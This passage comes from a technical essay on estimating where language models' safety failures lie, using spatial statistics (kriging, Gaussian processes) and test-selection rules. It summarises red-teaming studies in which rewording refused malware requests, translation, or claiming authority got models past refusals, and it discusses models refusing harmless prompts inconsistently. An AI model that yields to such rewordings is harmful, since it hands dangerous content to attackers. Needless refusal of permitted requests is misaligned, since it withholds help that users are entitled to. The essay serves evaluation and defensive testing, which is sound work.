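A regional trend is less useful if rewording a request changes the result as much as replacing it with a different request. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with requests for malicious software and related texts that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused. Each base prompt had 25 rewordings, and Heverin classified the responses by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 94.7%. Yet 27.7% of the base prompts for GPT-4o and 31.8% for GPT-4.1 had at least one *escape*, a rewording that got the model to produce some or all of the refused content.

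These figures suggest that small changes of wording often matter, but they could also arise if wording made no difference, because each rewording got only one response. A base prompt with a failure rate of 16% in every wording would show at least one escape in 25 attempts 99% of the time.

A more informative figure would be the *between-prompt share*, the part of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between base prompts. The rest comes from wording and chance. For GPT-4o there were 65 base prompts, 1,625 reworded requests and 71 escapes, and the escapes involved 18 of the base prompts. Let kᵢ be the number of escapes for base prompt i, and let p = 71/1,625 = 0.0437 be the overall escape rate. Then

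total variance = p(1 − p) = 0.0418,
between-prompt variance = (1/65) Σ (kᵢ/25)² − p².

The only unknown is the sum of the squares kᵢ². The counts kᵢ add up to 71, exactly 18 of them are above zero, and none can exceed 25. Under these conditions, the sum is smallest when the escapes are spread as evenly as possible and largest when they are as concentrated as possible.

| Escapes among the 18 affected base prompts | Sum of squares | Between-prompt share | Share after removing sampling noise |
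|---|---|---|---|
| 17 with 4, one with 3 | 281 | 12% | 8% |
| 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, and nine with 1 | 611 | 31% | 29% |
| Two with 25, one with 6, 15 with 1 | 1,301 | 72% | 71% |

The last column corrects for chance differences between base prompts, which would appear in 25 attempts even if their true rates were equal.

Given the totals, the between-prompt share could be anywhere from about 12% to 72%, a range that matters greatly for a map. If one rewording of a request has escaped refusal, another rewording of the same request would also escape about one time in eight in the most even case and almost three times in four in the most concentrated case.

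The upper end is implausible, because GPT-4o would have had to refuse two requests in their original wording and answer them in all 25 other wordings. The share can't be zero either, because if all 65 base prompts had the same escape rate, about 44 of them would have had at least one escape, and only 18 did. Some requests are clearly more vulnerable than others, and the number of escapes for each base prompt would show how much more. The totals for GPT-4.1 give nearly the same bounds.

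The design probably makes the share lower than in ordinary testing. All base prompts initially drew a refusal, which excludes requests that the models answer readily. Some rewordings also asked for a more general or less detailed answer, so they changed the request along with its wording.

Heverin found that the kind of content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. For GPT-4o, 16.0% of reworded requests for ransomware-related text escaped refusal, but none of those for executable malware did. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 24.0% and zero. This looks like a regional trend, but the groups may be very small. The nonzero rates match four and six escapes in 25 attempts, so each could have come from rewordings of a single base prompt.

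### Jumps between wordings of the same request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, took more care to separate the effect of wording from chance. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: standard English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. They ran every model at temperature 0. They also repeated the standard wording five times on two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of the responses often changed, but the verdict on whether they were unsafe never did.

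Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For the two models with repeated runs, chance explains almost none of these differences. Judge error is also a less likely explanation than in some other studies, because the judge agreed closely with a human on 185 responses, in both Chinese and English.

The forms of a request nevertheless tended to fail together. Between 12% and 28% of requests failed in at least one form, whereas 26% to 58% would have if the forms had failed independently at the same rates.

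The calculation used for GPT-4o gives tighter bounds here. For GPT-4o-mini, the published percentages correspond to 163 unsafe responses across 62 of the 370 requests. After correction for the small number of forms, the between-request share is 38% to 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 188 unsafe responses across 103 requests, which gives a share of 14% to 51%.

When chance hardly affects the outcome, this share is approximately the correlation between two wordings of the same request. The square of that correlation is the fraction of the variance that one exact test removes. Testing one wording would therefore remove between 14% and 56% of the variance for another wording for GPT-4o-mini, and between 2% and 26% for Gemini. The Gemini range assumes that Gemini's verdicts are as repeatable as those of the two models with repeated runs.

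It isn't clear how well these figures would apply to other rewordings. Three of the four alternative forms came from the same Chinese machine-translation software, which may have made them fail together more often. But translating a prompt changes it more than swapping a synonym does, so closer wordings might agree more. Zhou and colleagues did not measure failure rates against embedding distance, so their results can't be placed precisely on a variogram.

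No form of wording was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the standard wording, six were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe responses. These jumps depend on the combination of request and wording, so an evaluator can't remove them by giving each form of wording its own mean.

Models also refuse harmless requests inconsistently. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues found that 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in the standard wording but refused in another. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used a larger dataset, ParaGuard, with about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. They ran each model once on every prompt at temperature 0 and identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't".

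Each refused prompt was compared with the five nearest prompts that the model had accepted. A score measured how differently the model processed the refused and accepted prompts, based on its token embeddings, its next-token probabilities and how well it predicted each text. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts whose average score was at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two open models, refused almost the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%.

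Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with equal refusal rates can have very different local behavior. That may be true, but the hundredfold difference in how often scores crossed the threshold exaggerates how much the two models differ. Their average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the threshold of 0.75 is just above the first and well above the second, so a modest difference in average score produces a huge difference in how often scores cross it.

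The score also doesn't measure how often two paraphrases of the same prompt led to opposite decisions. A refused prompt's five accepted neighbors may come from other requests, and the prompt receives a score however distant they are. The rate of opposite decisions would be more useful for kriging because an indicator variogram requires it.

ParaGuard also provides some evidence of a trend. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of a group of 183 paraphrases with risky-looking language, compared with 3.2% to 6.4% in the other groups. But that is only 18 refusals, and searching for phrases is a crude way to detect them. When Zhou and colleagues tried a similar method on their own data, it missed most of a model's softly phrased refusals.

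Such results can still vary by chance at temperature 0. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received different verdicts in repeated runs at that setting, partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. Zhou and colleagues observed no noise, but that may not hold for other models and judges, so evaluators have to measure it each time.

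### Failure maps on two axes

Munshi and colleagues mapped failures on a grid of 625 cells, with indirectness and claimed authority as the two axes. They ran an automated search for harmful responses in as many cells as possible, sending 15,000 queries to each of three models. Two judge models scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

| Model | Cells with at least one prompt | Cells with a failure | Share |
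|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

For Llama-3-8B, the failures form one broad region with a few narrow gaps. The map for GPT-OSS-20B is fragmented, with cells that contain failures next to cells that don't. Its failures are most common among direct requests that claim little or moderate authority, and among requests that claim the most authority. Munshi and colleagues interpret this fragmentation as a rough surface on which small changes to a prompt can reverse the outcome.

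However, each cell shows only the worst prompt that the search found there, so the maps display maximum scores, not failure rates, and a maximum rises with the number of attempts. If the queries for Llama-3-8B had been spread evenly over its 394 cells, each cell would have received about 38. A uniform failure rate of 7% would then have produced at least one failure in about 94% of the cells, which is the share the map shows. The broad region could therefore come from a model that fails nearly always or from one that fails fairly rarely.

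Chance could also explain some of the fragmentation. If GPT-OSS-20B's queries had been spread evenly over the 227 cells, each cell would have received about 66. At a uniform failure rate of 1.5%, about 63% of the cells would then have had at least one failure, scattered at random. In the real map, 64% did. The real failures are more concentrated than chance would produce under even sampling, but the search did not spread its queries evenly, so the concentrations may partly reflect where it sent more queries.

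The search could also have made failure rates appear to vary smoothly. It produced new prompts mainly by altering ones already on the map, so neighboring cells may contain variants of the same prompt.

All three maps have horizontal bands where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. The paper suggests that models have thresholds for recognizing authority. The bands could also come from the language model that produced the coordinates. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so if that model mostly assigned multiples of 0.05, few prompts would land in the rows at 0.16–0.20, 0.36–0.40, 0.56–0.60 and 0.76–0.80, which would lower the maximum scores there. The gaps on the Llama-3-8B map are at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Counting the prompts in each row would be an easy way to check this explanation.

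The maps also depend on the scoring method and the run. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their harm score with a toxicity classifier, the number of cells with failures fell from 370 to 288 for Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. They also ran a shorter search three times on each of five other models. The number of cells with failures varied widely between runs for Llama 4 Maverick (mean 128, standard deviation 84) and much less for Claude Haiku 4.5 (mean 95, standard deviation 1.7).

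### Weighing regional trends against local jumps

The evidence for regional trends in failure rates is fairly strong for small open models. Broadwater and Broadwater found them by looking at neighboring prompts, and Larsen found them by looking at subjects. The two studies used different prompts and judges. Only *SAGE* measured how similarity changes with distance, and it did so for accuracy rather than failure rates. So there is good reason to expect some correlation between failure rates on related requests, but almost no information about how far it extends.

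Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence for local jumps, because they measured how often the verdict changed when the wording did not. The escapes in Heverin's tests and the fragmented map for GPT-OSS-20B may be due to wording, but chance could have produced much of both. The ParaGuard scores measure differences in how a model processes prompts, and these differences are only indirectly related to how often paraphrases lead to opposite decisions.

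Trends and jumps together suggest a variogram that starts well above zero, even after correction for sampling noise, and then rises with distance. The bounds for the five forms of wording roughly indicate this starting level, called the nugget. Differences between wordings would account for 25% to 62% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 49% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judge errors and the change of language may inflate these figures, but a nugget of zero would be hard to defend for either model.

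Only part of the remaining variance is regional. Different wordings of one request may share a failure rate that differs from those of neighboring requests. A model might reliably answer one question about locks in any wording and refuse every other question about them. Testing a prompt would then give little information about anything but its paraphrases. The hidden failures of Qwen and Gemma show that some correlation extends to other requests, but most of those failures fell outside the regions where early failures were common. The evidence therefore supports using kriging to estimate regional averages, in which differences between single prompts largely cancel, more than using it to predict the failure rate of one untested prompt.

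A nested test design with paraphrases and repeated responses would separate the effects of region, request and wording. *Brittlebench* uses a similar design but measures general robustness, not safety. It treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound because the estimate may include run-to-run variation. For the same reason, the variance within base prompts in Heverin's data is an upper bound on the effect of wording.

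None of these studies tested models as capable as the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models may fail less often on such prompts, which would make any pattern harder to detect. GPT-5-Mini had no failures in 452 cells, so its map cannot show whether any failures it does have lie close together.

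## Drawing the map and choosing the next tests

An evaluator who has a correlation model, however rough, can draw the coverage map in six steps.

1. Collect a pool of realistic prompts to serve as the locations on the map.
2. Calculate the kriging variance of each prompt in the pool, given the tests so far.
3. Convert each variance into the share of the prior variance that the tests have removed.
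4. Choose the share above which a prompt counts as covered.
5. Weight the prompts by expected use and by how serious a failure would be.
6. Show the predicted failure rates beside the map.

With the noise and correlation model fixed, the evaluator can repeat steps 2 to 5 for tests that haven't been run, and choose the next ones by how much they would improve the map.

### Choosing the prompts to map

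The pool can differ from the list of prompts available for testing. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) distinguishes the locations where a sensor can go from those where someone wants a prediction. For example, an AI company might be free to compute embeddings of private user messages but not to show the model's answers to outside judges. The map can still include those messages, with public prompts as the tests.

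*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, assembles its pool from existing data. It combines unsafe requests from S-Eval with real conversations from WildChat that WildChat's creators had labeled safe. Together the two sources hold over 200,000 prompts in English and Chinese. The benchmark divides the unsafe prompts into 18 groups by risk category and language, and the safe ones into two groups by language. It then randomly samples 1% of each group, for a total of 1,993 prompts.

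Sampling this way guarantees that every category appears, but the categories keep the proportions of the two source datasets. An evaluator who wants the map to represent expected use has to reweight the groups.

Looking for empty areas in the embedding space can't replace the pool, because most of the space contains no possible prompt. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) found that texts occupy only a narrow cap of the sphere on which their embeddings lie. The median cosine similarity between two texts about games on the Steam store was 0.41, compared with close to zero for two random directions. A random direction is therefore far from all texts, including those nobody has written yet.

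The study checked whether this was only a side effect of embeddings sharing a common direction. It removed that direction in several ways and picked new far-away points in each corrected space. In all 30 combinations of text collection, embedding model and correction, these points were still farther from every existing text than 99% of real texts are from their nearest neighbor. In 28 of the 30, they were also that far from every text that appeared later. The study also gave a language model the eight texts nearest to such a point, asked it to write a new text that would fall at the point, and told it how close each attempt came. The model mostly produced texts similar to those eight.

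A gap in the tests is therefore a real or realistic prompt with no informative test nearby. The map covers only the prompts in its pool, so if users start asking for something the pool doesn't contain, that gap won't appear on the map. Adding recent prompts from time to time reduces this problem.

### The share of variance removed

The coverage of prompt x is

coverage(x) = 1 − V(x) / C(0),

where V(x) is the kriging variance and C(0) the variance before any testing. In the earlier two-prompt example, the coverage at position 0.5 was 39% with exact rates and 21% with ten responses per tested prompt.

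Coverage is always between zero and one under simple kriging, but it can be negative when the mean is unknown. At position 5 in the example, ordinary kriging gives a coverage of −51%. Setting negative values to zero keeps the map readable.

The map's legend should also name the scale. A model of the log-odds of failure gives coverage on the log-odds scale, and the same tests could give a different figure on the failure-rate scale.

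An evaluator can use block kriging to map the coverage of regional averages rather than single prompts. The two maps can look very different. If the nugget is half the variance, a large region's average can have coverage near 100% even though no untested prompt in it has coverage above 50%.

High coverage doesn't mean the tests were demanding, because kriging variance is the same for a demanding prompt and an easy one in the same position. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, want a coverage score to rise when a test set contains prompts that can trigger harmful behavior.

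The threshold in step 4 is a judgment about how much uncertainty is acceptable. Removing half of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, for example from 0.10 to 0.07. Halving the standard deviation requires a coverage of 75%.

### How far one test reaches

Suppose there is one noiseless test, no nugget, and an exponential correlation. At distance d, the correlation with the test is exp(−d/a), and the share of variance removed is its square, exp(−2d/a). Setting this equal to a threshold t gives the *coverage distance*, the farthest a prompt can be from the test and still count as covered:

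d = (a/2) ln(1/t).

For a threshold of one half, this is 0.35a. The range parameter a therefore overstates the reach of a single test, which removes only 14% of the variance at distance a.

The table applies the formula to the shortest and longest ranges that *SAGE* found for task accuracy, 0.174 and 0.663 in cosine distance.

| Share of variance removed | Coverage distance | If a = 0.174 | If a = 0.663 |
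|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.69a | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.35a | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.14a | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.05a | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These distances are short compared with the typical cosine distance between the Steam texts, which was 0.59. If the prompts in a pool were as spread out as those texts, testing one prompt would reduce the variance at a typical other prompt by 17% with the longer range and by 0.1% with the shorter one.

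The choice of range also greatly affects how many tests are needed. Cosine distance is half the square of straight-line distance, so the longer range reaches about 1.95 times as far in a straight line. If the prompts have an intrinsic dimension of 3, covering them with the shorter range takes about 7 times as many tests as with the longer one. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, it takes about 800 times as many.

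A nugget shortens the coverage distance further. If a share ν of the variance comes from real differences between near-identical prompts, one exact test removes a fraction (1 − ν)² exp(−2d/a) of the variance at distance d. With ν at 25%, the test removes at least half of the variance only at prompts within 0.06a. Once ν exceeds 29%, no single test can remove half of the variance at any other prompt, however close. The bounds from Zhou and colleagues' five-wording experiment imply that, at a 50% threshold, an exact test of one wording would never cover another wording of the same request for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4o-mini, it would cover another wording only if the effect of wording is near its lower bound.

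Sampling noise has a similar effect. In the example with a field variance of 0.01 and a mean failure rate of 0.10, a hundred responses to the tested prompt give a coverage distance of 0.30a at the 50% threshold. Ten responses reduce it to 0.03a. With five responses, one test can't remove half of the variance even at the tested prompt.

Several tests together can predict a prompt's result better than any one of them. Krause and colleagues criticize the idea that each sensor covers a fixed disk, because a location too far from every single sensor for a good prediction may still be predictable from all of them combined. Suppose four exact tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with a prompt and 0.25 with one another. Each alone would remove 25% of the prompt's variance, and together they would remove 57%. The coverage distance gives a rough idea of how many tests a pool needs, but the map should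 come from the full kriging formula.

### Weighting by use and severity

An unweighted map gives a prompt that one user sends in a year the same weight as one that millions send every day. To estimate how much of expected use the tests cover, the evaluator adds up the target-distribution weights w(x) of all covered prompts. The total might be 30%, for example.

Weighting regions by expected use alone would give almost no importance to rare requests with very serious consequences, so the evaluator can also assign each region a severity weight and rank regions by expected use × severity × (1 − coverage). The figures below are invented.

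| Region | Share of use | Severity | Coverage | Priority by use alone | Priority by use and severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 60% | 1 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Medicine doses | 10% | 20 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Weapons | 0.1% | 1,000 | 70% | 0.0003 | 0.30 |

Weighting by use alone would send nearly all further tests to cooking. With the severity weights, medicine doses come first and weapons are no longer negligible. Severity weights are value judgments, and changing them can reorder the list, so it helps to publish the map with and without them. Neither version accounts for attackers, who pick prompts for their chance of success. To cover attacks, the evaluator could set a minimum coverage for each dangerous region, regardless of how often ordinary users' prompts fall in it.

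### Showing predictions beside the map

Readers need a map of predictions to see where the known failures are, and a map of variance to see which regions are untested, because an untested region would look average on the prediction map. Krause and colleagues present both maps for temperatures in a research laboratory with 54 sensors. Their variance map has two bumps in the middle of the building, where there were no sensors. The temperature map alone does not show that the values there are less reliable.

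For a safety evaluation, the pair of maps separates four situations.

| | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Low predicted rate** | Nearby tests mostly passed | Mostly the assumed mean, with little evidence behind it |
| **High predicted rate** | Nearby tests failed often | A few failures at some distance, or a high assumed mean |

A high predicted rate with low variance is a reason to fix the model, while high variance is a reason to run more tests.

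### Rules for choosing the next test

The simplest rule spreads tests evenly by always choosing the prompt farthest from its nearest tested prompt. It needs a distance measure but no correlation model, so it suits a first round. *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes* (2022) treats it as a baseline to beat. In Krause and colleagues' experiments, placements based on a correlation model fitted to data beat those based on geometry alone.

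The benefit of spacing tests evenly depends on whether the distance between them reflects differences in behavior. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) shortens benchmarks by keeping prompts that are not close neighbors. It measured each prompt's difficulty by the share of 66 language models that solved it. Difficulty was only weakly related to position in embedding space, with correlations from −0.05 to 0.32 across six embedding models and four benchmarks when using cosine distance. Spacing prompts evenly by embedding would not reliably space them evenly by difficulty.

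Other rules use the correlation model, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a pool contains 20 prompts, each with a prior variance of 1. Nineteen have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, and the last is uncorrelated with the rest. The evaluator has measured one of the 19 without error and can test one more prompt.

| | Another related prompt | The unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|
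| Its variance before the new test | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Variance removed, added up over the pool | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| Variance removed from the pool's average rate | 0.087 | 0.0025 |
| Gain in mutual information | 0.21 | 0 |

*Highest variance* selects the unrelated prompt. Statisticians also call this rule maximum entropy sampling, because the entropy of a normal variable, a measure of its uncertainty, rises with its variance. The rule leaves no prompt in the pool extremely uncertain, which is useful when any prompt might matter. Its weakness is that it does not account for what testing one prompt would reveal about others. Krause and colleagues found that it places sensors along the walls of a room, where half of the area each sensor could measure lies outside. In a pool of prompts, it would similarly favor oddities such as garbled text or a language that hardly any users write in.

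*Lowest average variance* selects another related prompt, because testing it also improves the predictions for the remaining 17. This rule suits an evaluator who wants a good map of individual prompts. It switches to the unrelated prompt after three exact tests of related prompts, because a fourth would reduce the total variance by 0.86, while testing the unrelated prompt would reduce it by 1.00.

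An evaluator who only wants the pool's average failure rate should minimize the variance of that average. This favors the related prompts more strongly, by a factor of 35 here, because their errors tend to go in the same direction, so a single test corrects many of them.

*Mutual information* measures how much the tested prompts reveal about the untested ones. In 1984, Caselton and Zidek proposed using it to choose measurement sites. In practice, the evaluator divides each candidate's variance given the tests so far by its variance given all the other untested prompts, and chooses the candidate with the highest ratio. A high ratio means that the prompt is poorly known now but closely connected to the rest of the pool. The unrelated prompt has a ratio of exactly one, so testing it adds no mutual information. In the example, this rule would not choose it until the evaluator had tested at least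 nine related prompts, which is a serious drawback if the unrelated prompt is a dangerous request.

Krause and colleagues compared these criteria on indoor temperatures and on rainfall in the Pacific Northwest. Mutual information gave more accurate predictions with fewer sensors than the highest-variance rule and several other standard designs. They report an objection by Caselton, Zidek and others that mutual information requires an accurate model of how all the locations vary together, and reply that such models are now well understood. Even if that is true for temperature in a building, it is not yet true for failure rates in prompt space, so the objection still applies here.

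Finding the best set of tests under the highest-variance or mutual-information criterion is computationally intractable for large pools, so evaluators usually choose one test at a time. For mutual information, Krause and colleagues proved that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value, apart from a small error, as long as the pool is much larger than the number of tests chosen. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a test adds less when more tests have already been chosen. On a problem with 16 possible locations, choosing one at a time always came within 5% of the best solution. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) describes a refinement that swaps chosen locations for unchosen ones until no swap improves the result.

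Tests can also differ in cost. A long conversation scored by a human might cost a hundred times as much as a short question scored automatically. Krause and colleagues account for this by dividing each candidate's gain by its cost.

### Searching for the edge of a failure region

The rules so far use the observed failure rates only to fit the correlation model. But an evaluator may care less about exact rates than about which prompts exceed an acceptable limit. In that case, it makes sense to test prompts where it is still unclear whether the failure rate exceeds the limit.

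Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for self-driving software. Their method, GUARD, fits a Gaussian process to simulated driving tests and chooses the next test by the highest value of

β × standard deviation − |prediction − limit|.

The first term favors uncertain situations and the second favors those predicted to be close to the limit. The constant β sets the balance between them. Applied to three prompts, with a limit of 5% on the failure rate and β = 2, the rule gives these scores:

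| Predicted failure rate | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.00 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.06 |
| 30% | 5% | −0.15 |

The highest-variance rule would choose the third prompt, although it almost certainly exceeds the limit already. GUARD's rule chooses the second.

After the last test, GUARD divides all situations into three regions. The pass region contains those that meet the safety limit with at least a chosen probability, the fail region contains those that miss it with at least that probability, and the unknown region contains the rest. Safety engineers can use the unknown region to see which situations the tests have not settled.

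Tu and colleagues tried GUARD on ten driving scenarios, each with five adjustable parameters such as the speed of another car. The driving system failed if it came within one meter of a collision. GUARD ran 1,000 tests per scenario, choosing the first 200 by highest variance to get a usable correlation model. It identified 58.9% of the failing situations, compared with 25.0% for tests on a regular grid. Of the situations it labeled as passes, 5.9% were failures, compared with 18.9% for the grid.

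GUARD still missed about four in ten failing situations, and driving is an easier case than language. Each simulation returns a distance in meters that shows how close the car came to failing, whereas a response to a prompt usually gets only a pass or a fail. The simulations also vary only five parameters, while prompts can vary in many more ways. Tu and colleagues took the true outcomes from a fine grid of simulations and interpolated linearly between grid points. This may make the outcomes smoother than real ones, which would favor a method that assumes smoothness.

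The exact edge of a failure region matters less if hardly anyone sends prompts near it. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, estimate the overall probability of a rare failure. They argue that tests should go mainly to places where failures are both likely and common in use, rather than to locating the edge. Their method uses a Gaussian process to predict where failures are, draws more tests from those places, and corrects for the oversampling by weighting each result.

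Suppose a region makes up 1% of use and the model fails 20% of the time there and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.2%. With 500 random tests, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. If the evaluator runs 250 of the tests in the region and weights its failure rate by 1%, the standard error falls to 0.025 percentage points.

The other 250 tests are still necessary because the Gaussian process may have missed some failure regions. Renganathan and Booth point out that an earlier method of this kind could miss isolated regions if its first tests were not varied enough. Their method always draws some tests from the ordinary distribution of inputs, but it assumes that a given input either always fails or never does. When a prompt fails only some of the time, the best sampling probability is proportional to w(x)√p(x), so a prompt with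 a 4% failure rate should get twice as many tests as an equally common one with a 1% rate.

The rules serve the following purposes.

| Rule | Best suited to | Uses predicted failure rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | A first round, before there is a correlation model | No |
| Highest variance | Leaving no prompt in the pool very uncertain | No |
| Lowest average variance | Predicting individual prompts across the pool | No |
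| Lowest variance of the average | Estimating the overall failure rate | No |
| Mutual information | Predicting untested prompts with a reliable correlation model | No |
| Edge of a failure region | Sorting prompts into pass, fail and unknown | Yes |
| Likely failures, weighted by use | Estimating the probability of rare failures | Yes |

### How variance-led selection performed on language models

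Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of these ideas on language models. Their ProEval framework selects the question that would most reduce the variance of the estimated average error rate. This choice doesn't depend on the answers observed so far, so ProEval can choose a whole batch of questions in advance and run them in parallel.

They compared three *priors*, meaning the mean and covariances that the Gaussian process has before it sees any result from the new model.

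- Score features take both the mean and the covariances from other models' results on the same questions.
- Raw embeddings take the covariances from distances between the questions' text embeddings. In the main comparison, the mean still comes from other models' results.
- Trained embeddings pass through a small neural network, fitted to past results, which supplies both the mean and the covariances.

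The benchmarks had 700 to 2,000 questions each, so a budget of 1% allowed 7 to 20 questions. The table shows the error in the estimated error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percentage points. Random sampling averages the results of randomly chosen questions.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Raw embeddings | Trained embeddings | Score features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 10.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
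| DIVE | 10.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GQA | 5.2 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Jigsaw | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| SVAMP | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| ToxicChat | 6.4 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Score features beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. Raw embeddings did worse than random sampling on seven, and trained embeddings did worse on five. Four of the benchmarks (DICES, DIVE, Jigsaw and ToxicChat) concern safety, but they measure how well a model's safety judgments match human labels. None of the nine measures how often a model itself gives harmful answers.

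Huang and colleagues also ran each prior with randomly chosen questions, which separates the effect of the selection rule from that of the prior. Choosing questions by variance was more accurate than choosing them at random on seven of nine benchmarks with score features, but on only four with raw embeddings. This pattern is consistent with the expectation that minimizing variance helps only if the covariances used to compute it are roughly right.

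The poor result for raw embeddings may be partly bad luck. Variance-led selection always picks the same questions, so each figure in its columns is a single estimate from at most 20 answers, while those for random sampling are averages over five runs. Replacing the prior mean with a constant 0.5, as for a benchmark on which no model has been tested, cut the error on ToxicChat from 12.5 points to 0.3 but raised it on DICES from 17.8 to 26.0. With this cruder mean, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks.

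Gemini 2.5 Flash is also unusual. Huang and colleagues tested 15 other models, and raw embeddings beat random sampling on most benchmarks for 14 of them, and in 92 of 131 comparisons across all 15. These comparisons again took the prior mean from other models' results, so part of the success may come from knowing which questions are hard rather than from the distances. An evaluator with new safety prompts and no earlier results wouldn't have that advantage.

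A better embedding model seems to reduce the error. In a preliminary test with 50 questions from StrategyQA, the raw-embedding version's error ranged from 4.3 points with the best of four embedding models to 9.0 with the smallest.

Huang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process classifier in place of normal noise. Its estimates of the error rate were off by 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for the trained embeddings with normal noise. On SVAMP, the classifier was still slightly better than random sampling.

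Score features work only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their estimates were often within one percentage point of the error rate after one or two questions. One or two answers contain very little information about a new model, so nearly all of the estimate must come from the earlier models. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, score features missed the error rate on GSM8K by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Grouping the models by their results on other benchmarks can identify Gemma 3 12B as an outlier. But a newly trained model could resemble its predecessors on other benchmarks and still differ from them on the one being estimated.

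Huang and colleagues prove that the score-feature estimate is unbiased if all models' results come from the same Gaussian process. They also prove a bound on its error, but the bound is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. They suggest that developers may meet this condition while building a model, when they have many intermediate versions to compare. An evaluation with sixteen models and 700 or more questions is far from meeting it.

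### Finding failures with the same model

ProEval also searches for failures. It keeps the questions for which the prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation exceeds a chosen failure threshold, then selects the one with the highest variance. The threshold steers the search towards likely failures, and choosing the highest variance steers it towards parts of the pool that it has not explored.

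Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of the StrategyQA questions that this rule selected with raw embeddings, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. On GSM8K, the figures were 30% and 7%. Trained embeddings did about equally well, with failure rates of 46% on StrategyQA and 28% on GSM8K. Raw embeddings may have done well here and badly in the table above because finding failures only requires ranking likely failures near the top, while estimating an average requires predictions at the right level.

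The selected questions were more alike than random ones, with an embedding diversity of about 0.7, compared with 1.0 for random selection. Because the rule is designed to pick likely failures, the 48% failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails on the benchmark as a whole.

A second version gives the selected questions to another model, Gemini 3 Pro, as examples for writing new and harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 40% of the new StrategyQA-style questions and 28% of the new mathematics questions, compared with 22% and 6% when the examples were chosen at random, and 30% and 7% when there were no examples. Assigning each new question a topic made the results more varied, but on StrategyQA it lowered the failure rate with raw embeddings to 26%, below the 30% for questions written without examples.

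Generated questions can have wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues checked 80 by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% of them correctly. They did not run the search on harmful requests, where the generator might refuse to write the prompts and a judge would have to decide whether each response counts as a failure, without a checkable answer to compare it to.

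## Where a low variance gives false assurance

A low kriging variance for a prompt means that the prediction should be accurate if the correlation model is right and the system hasn't changed since the tests. A low-variance prediction can still be inaccurate for at least eight reasons. More tests of the same kind fix some of these problems, but others require a different model or a different way of testing.

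| Cause | Sign in the test results | Would more tests of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| The variance ignores local results | Errors are larger where failure rates are higher | No, the model has to change |
| The fitted variogram is uncertain | Leaving out a few prompts changes the range | Yes |
| The assumed smoothness is wrong | Close pairs differ more than the curve predicts | Yes, if they are close together |
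| Topics vary differently | Each topic has a different variogram | Yes, with a model that allows for it |
| Behavior changes abruptly | Neighboring prompts have very different failure rates | Only near the edge |
| Failures sit in narrow regions | Often none | Very slowly |
| Attackers search for failures | None | No |
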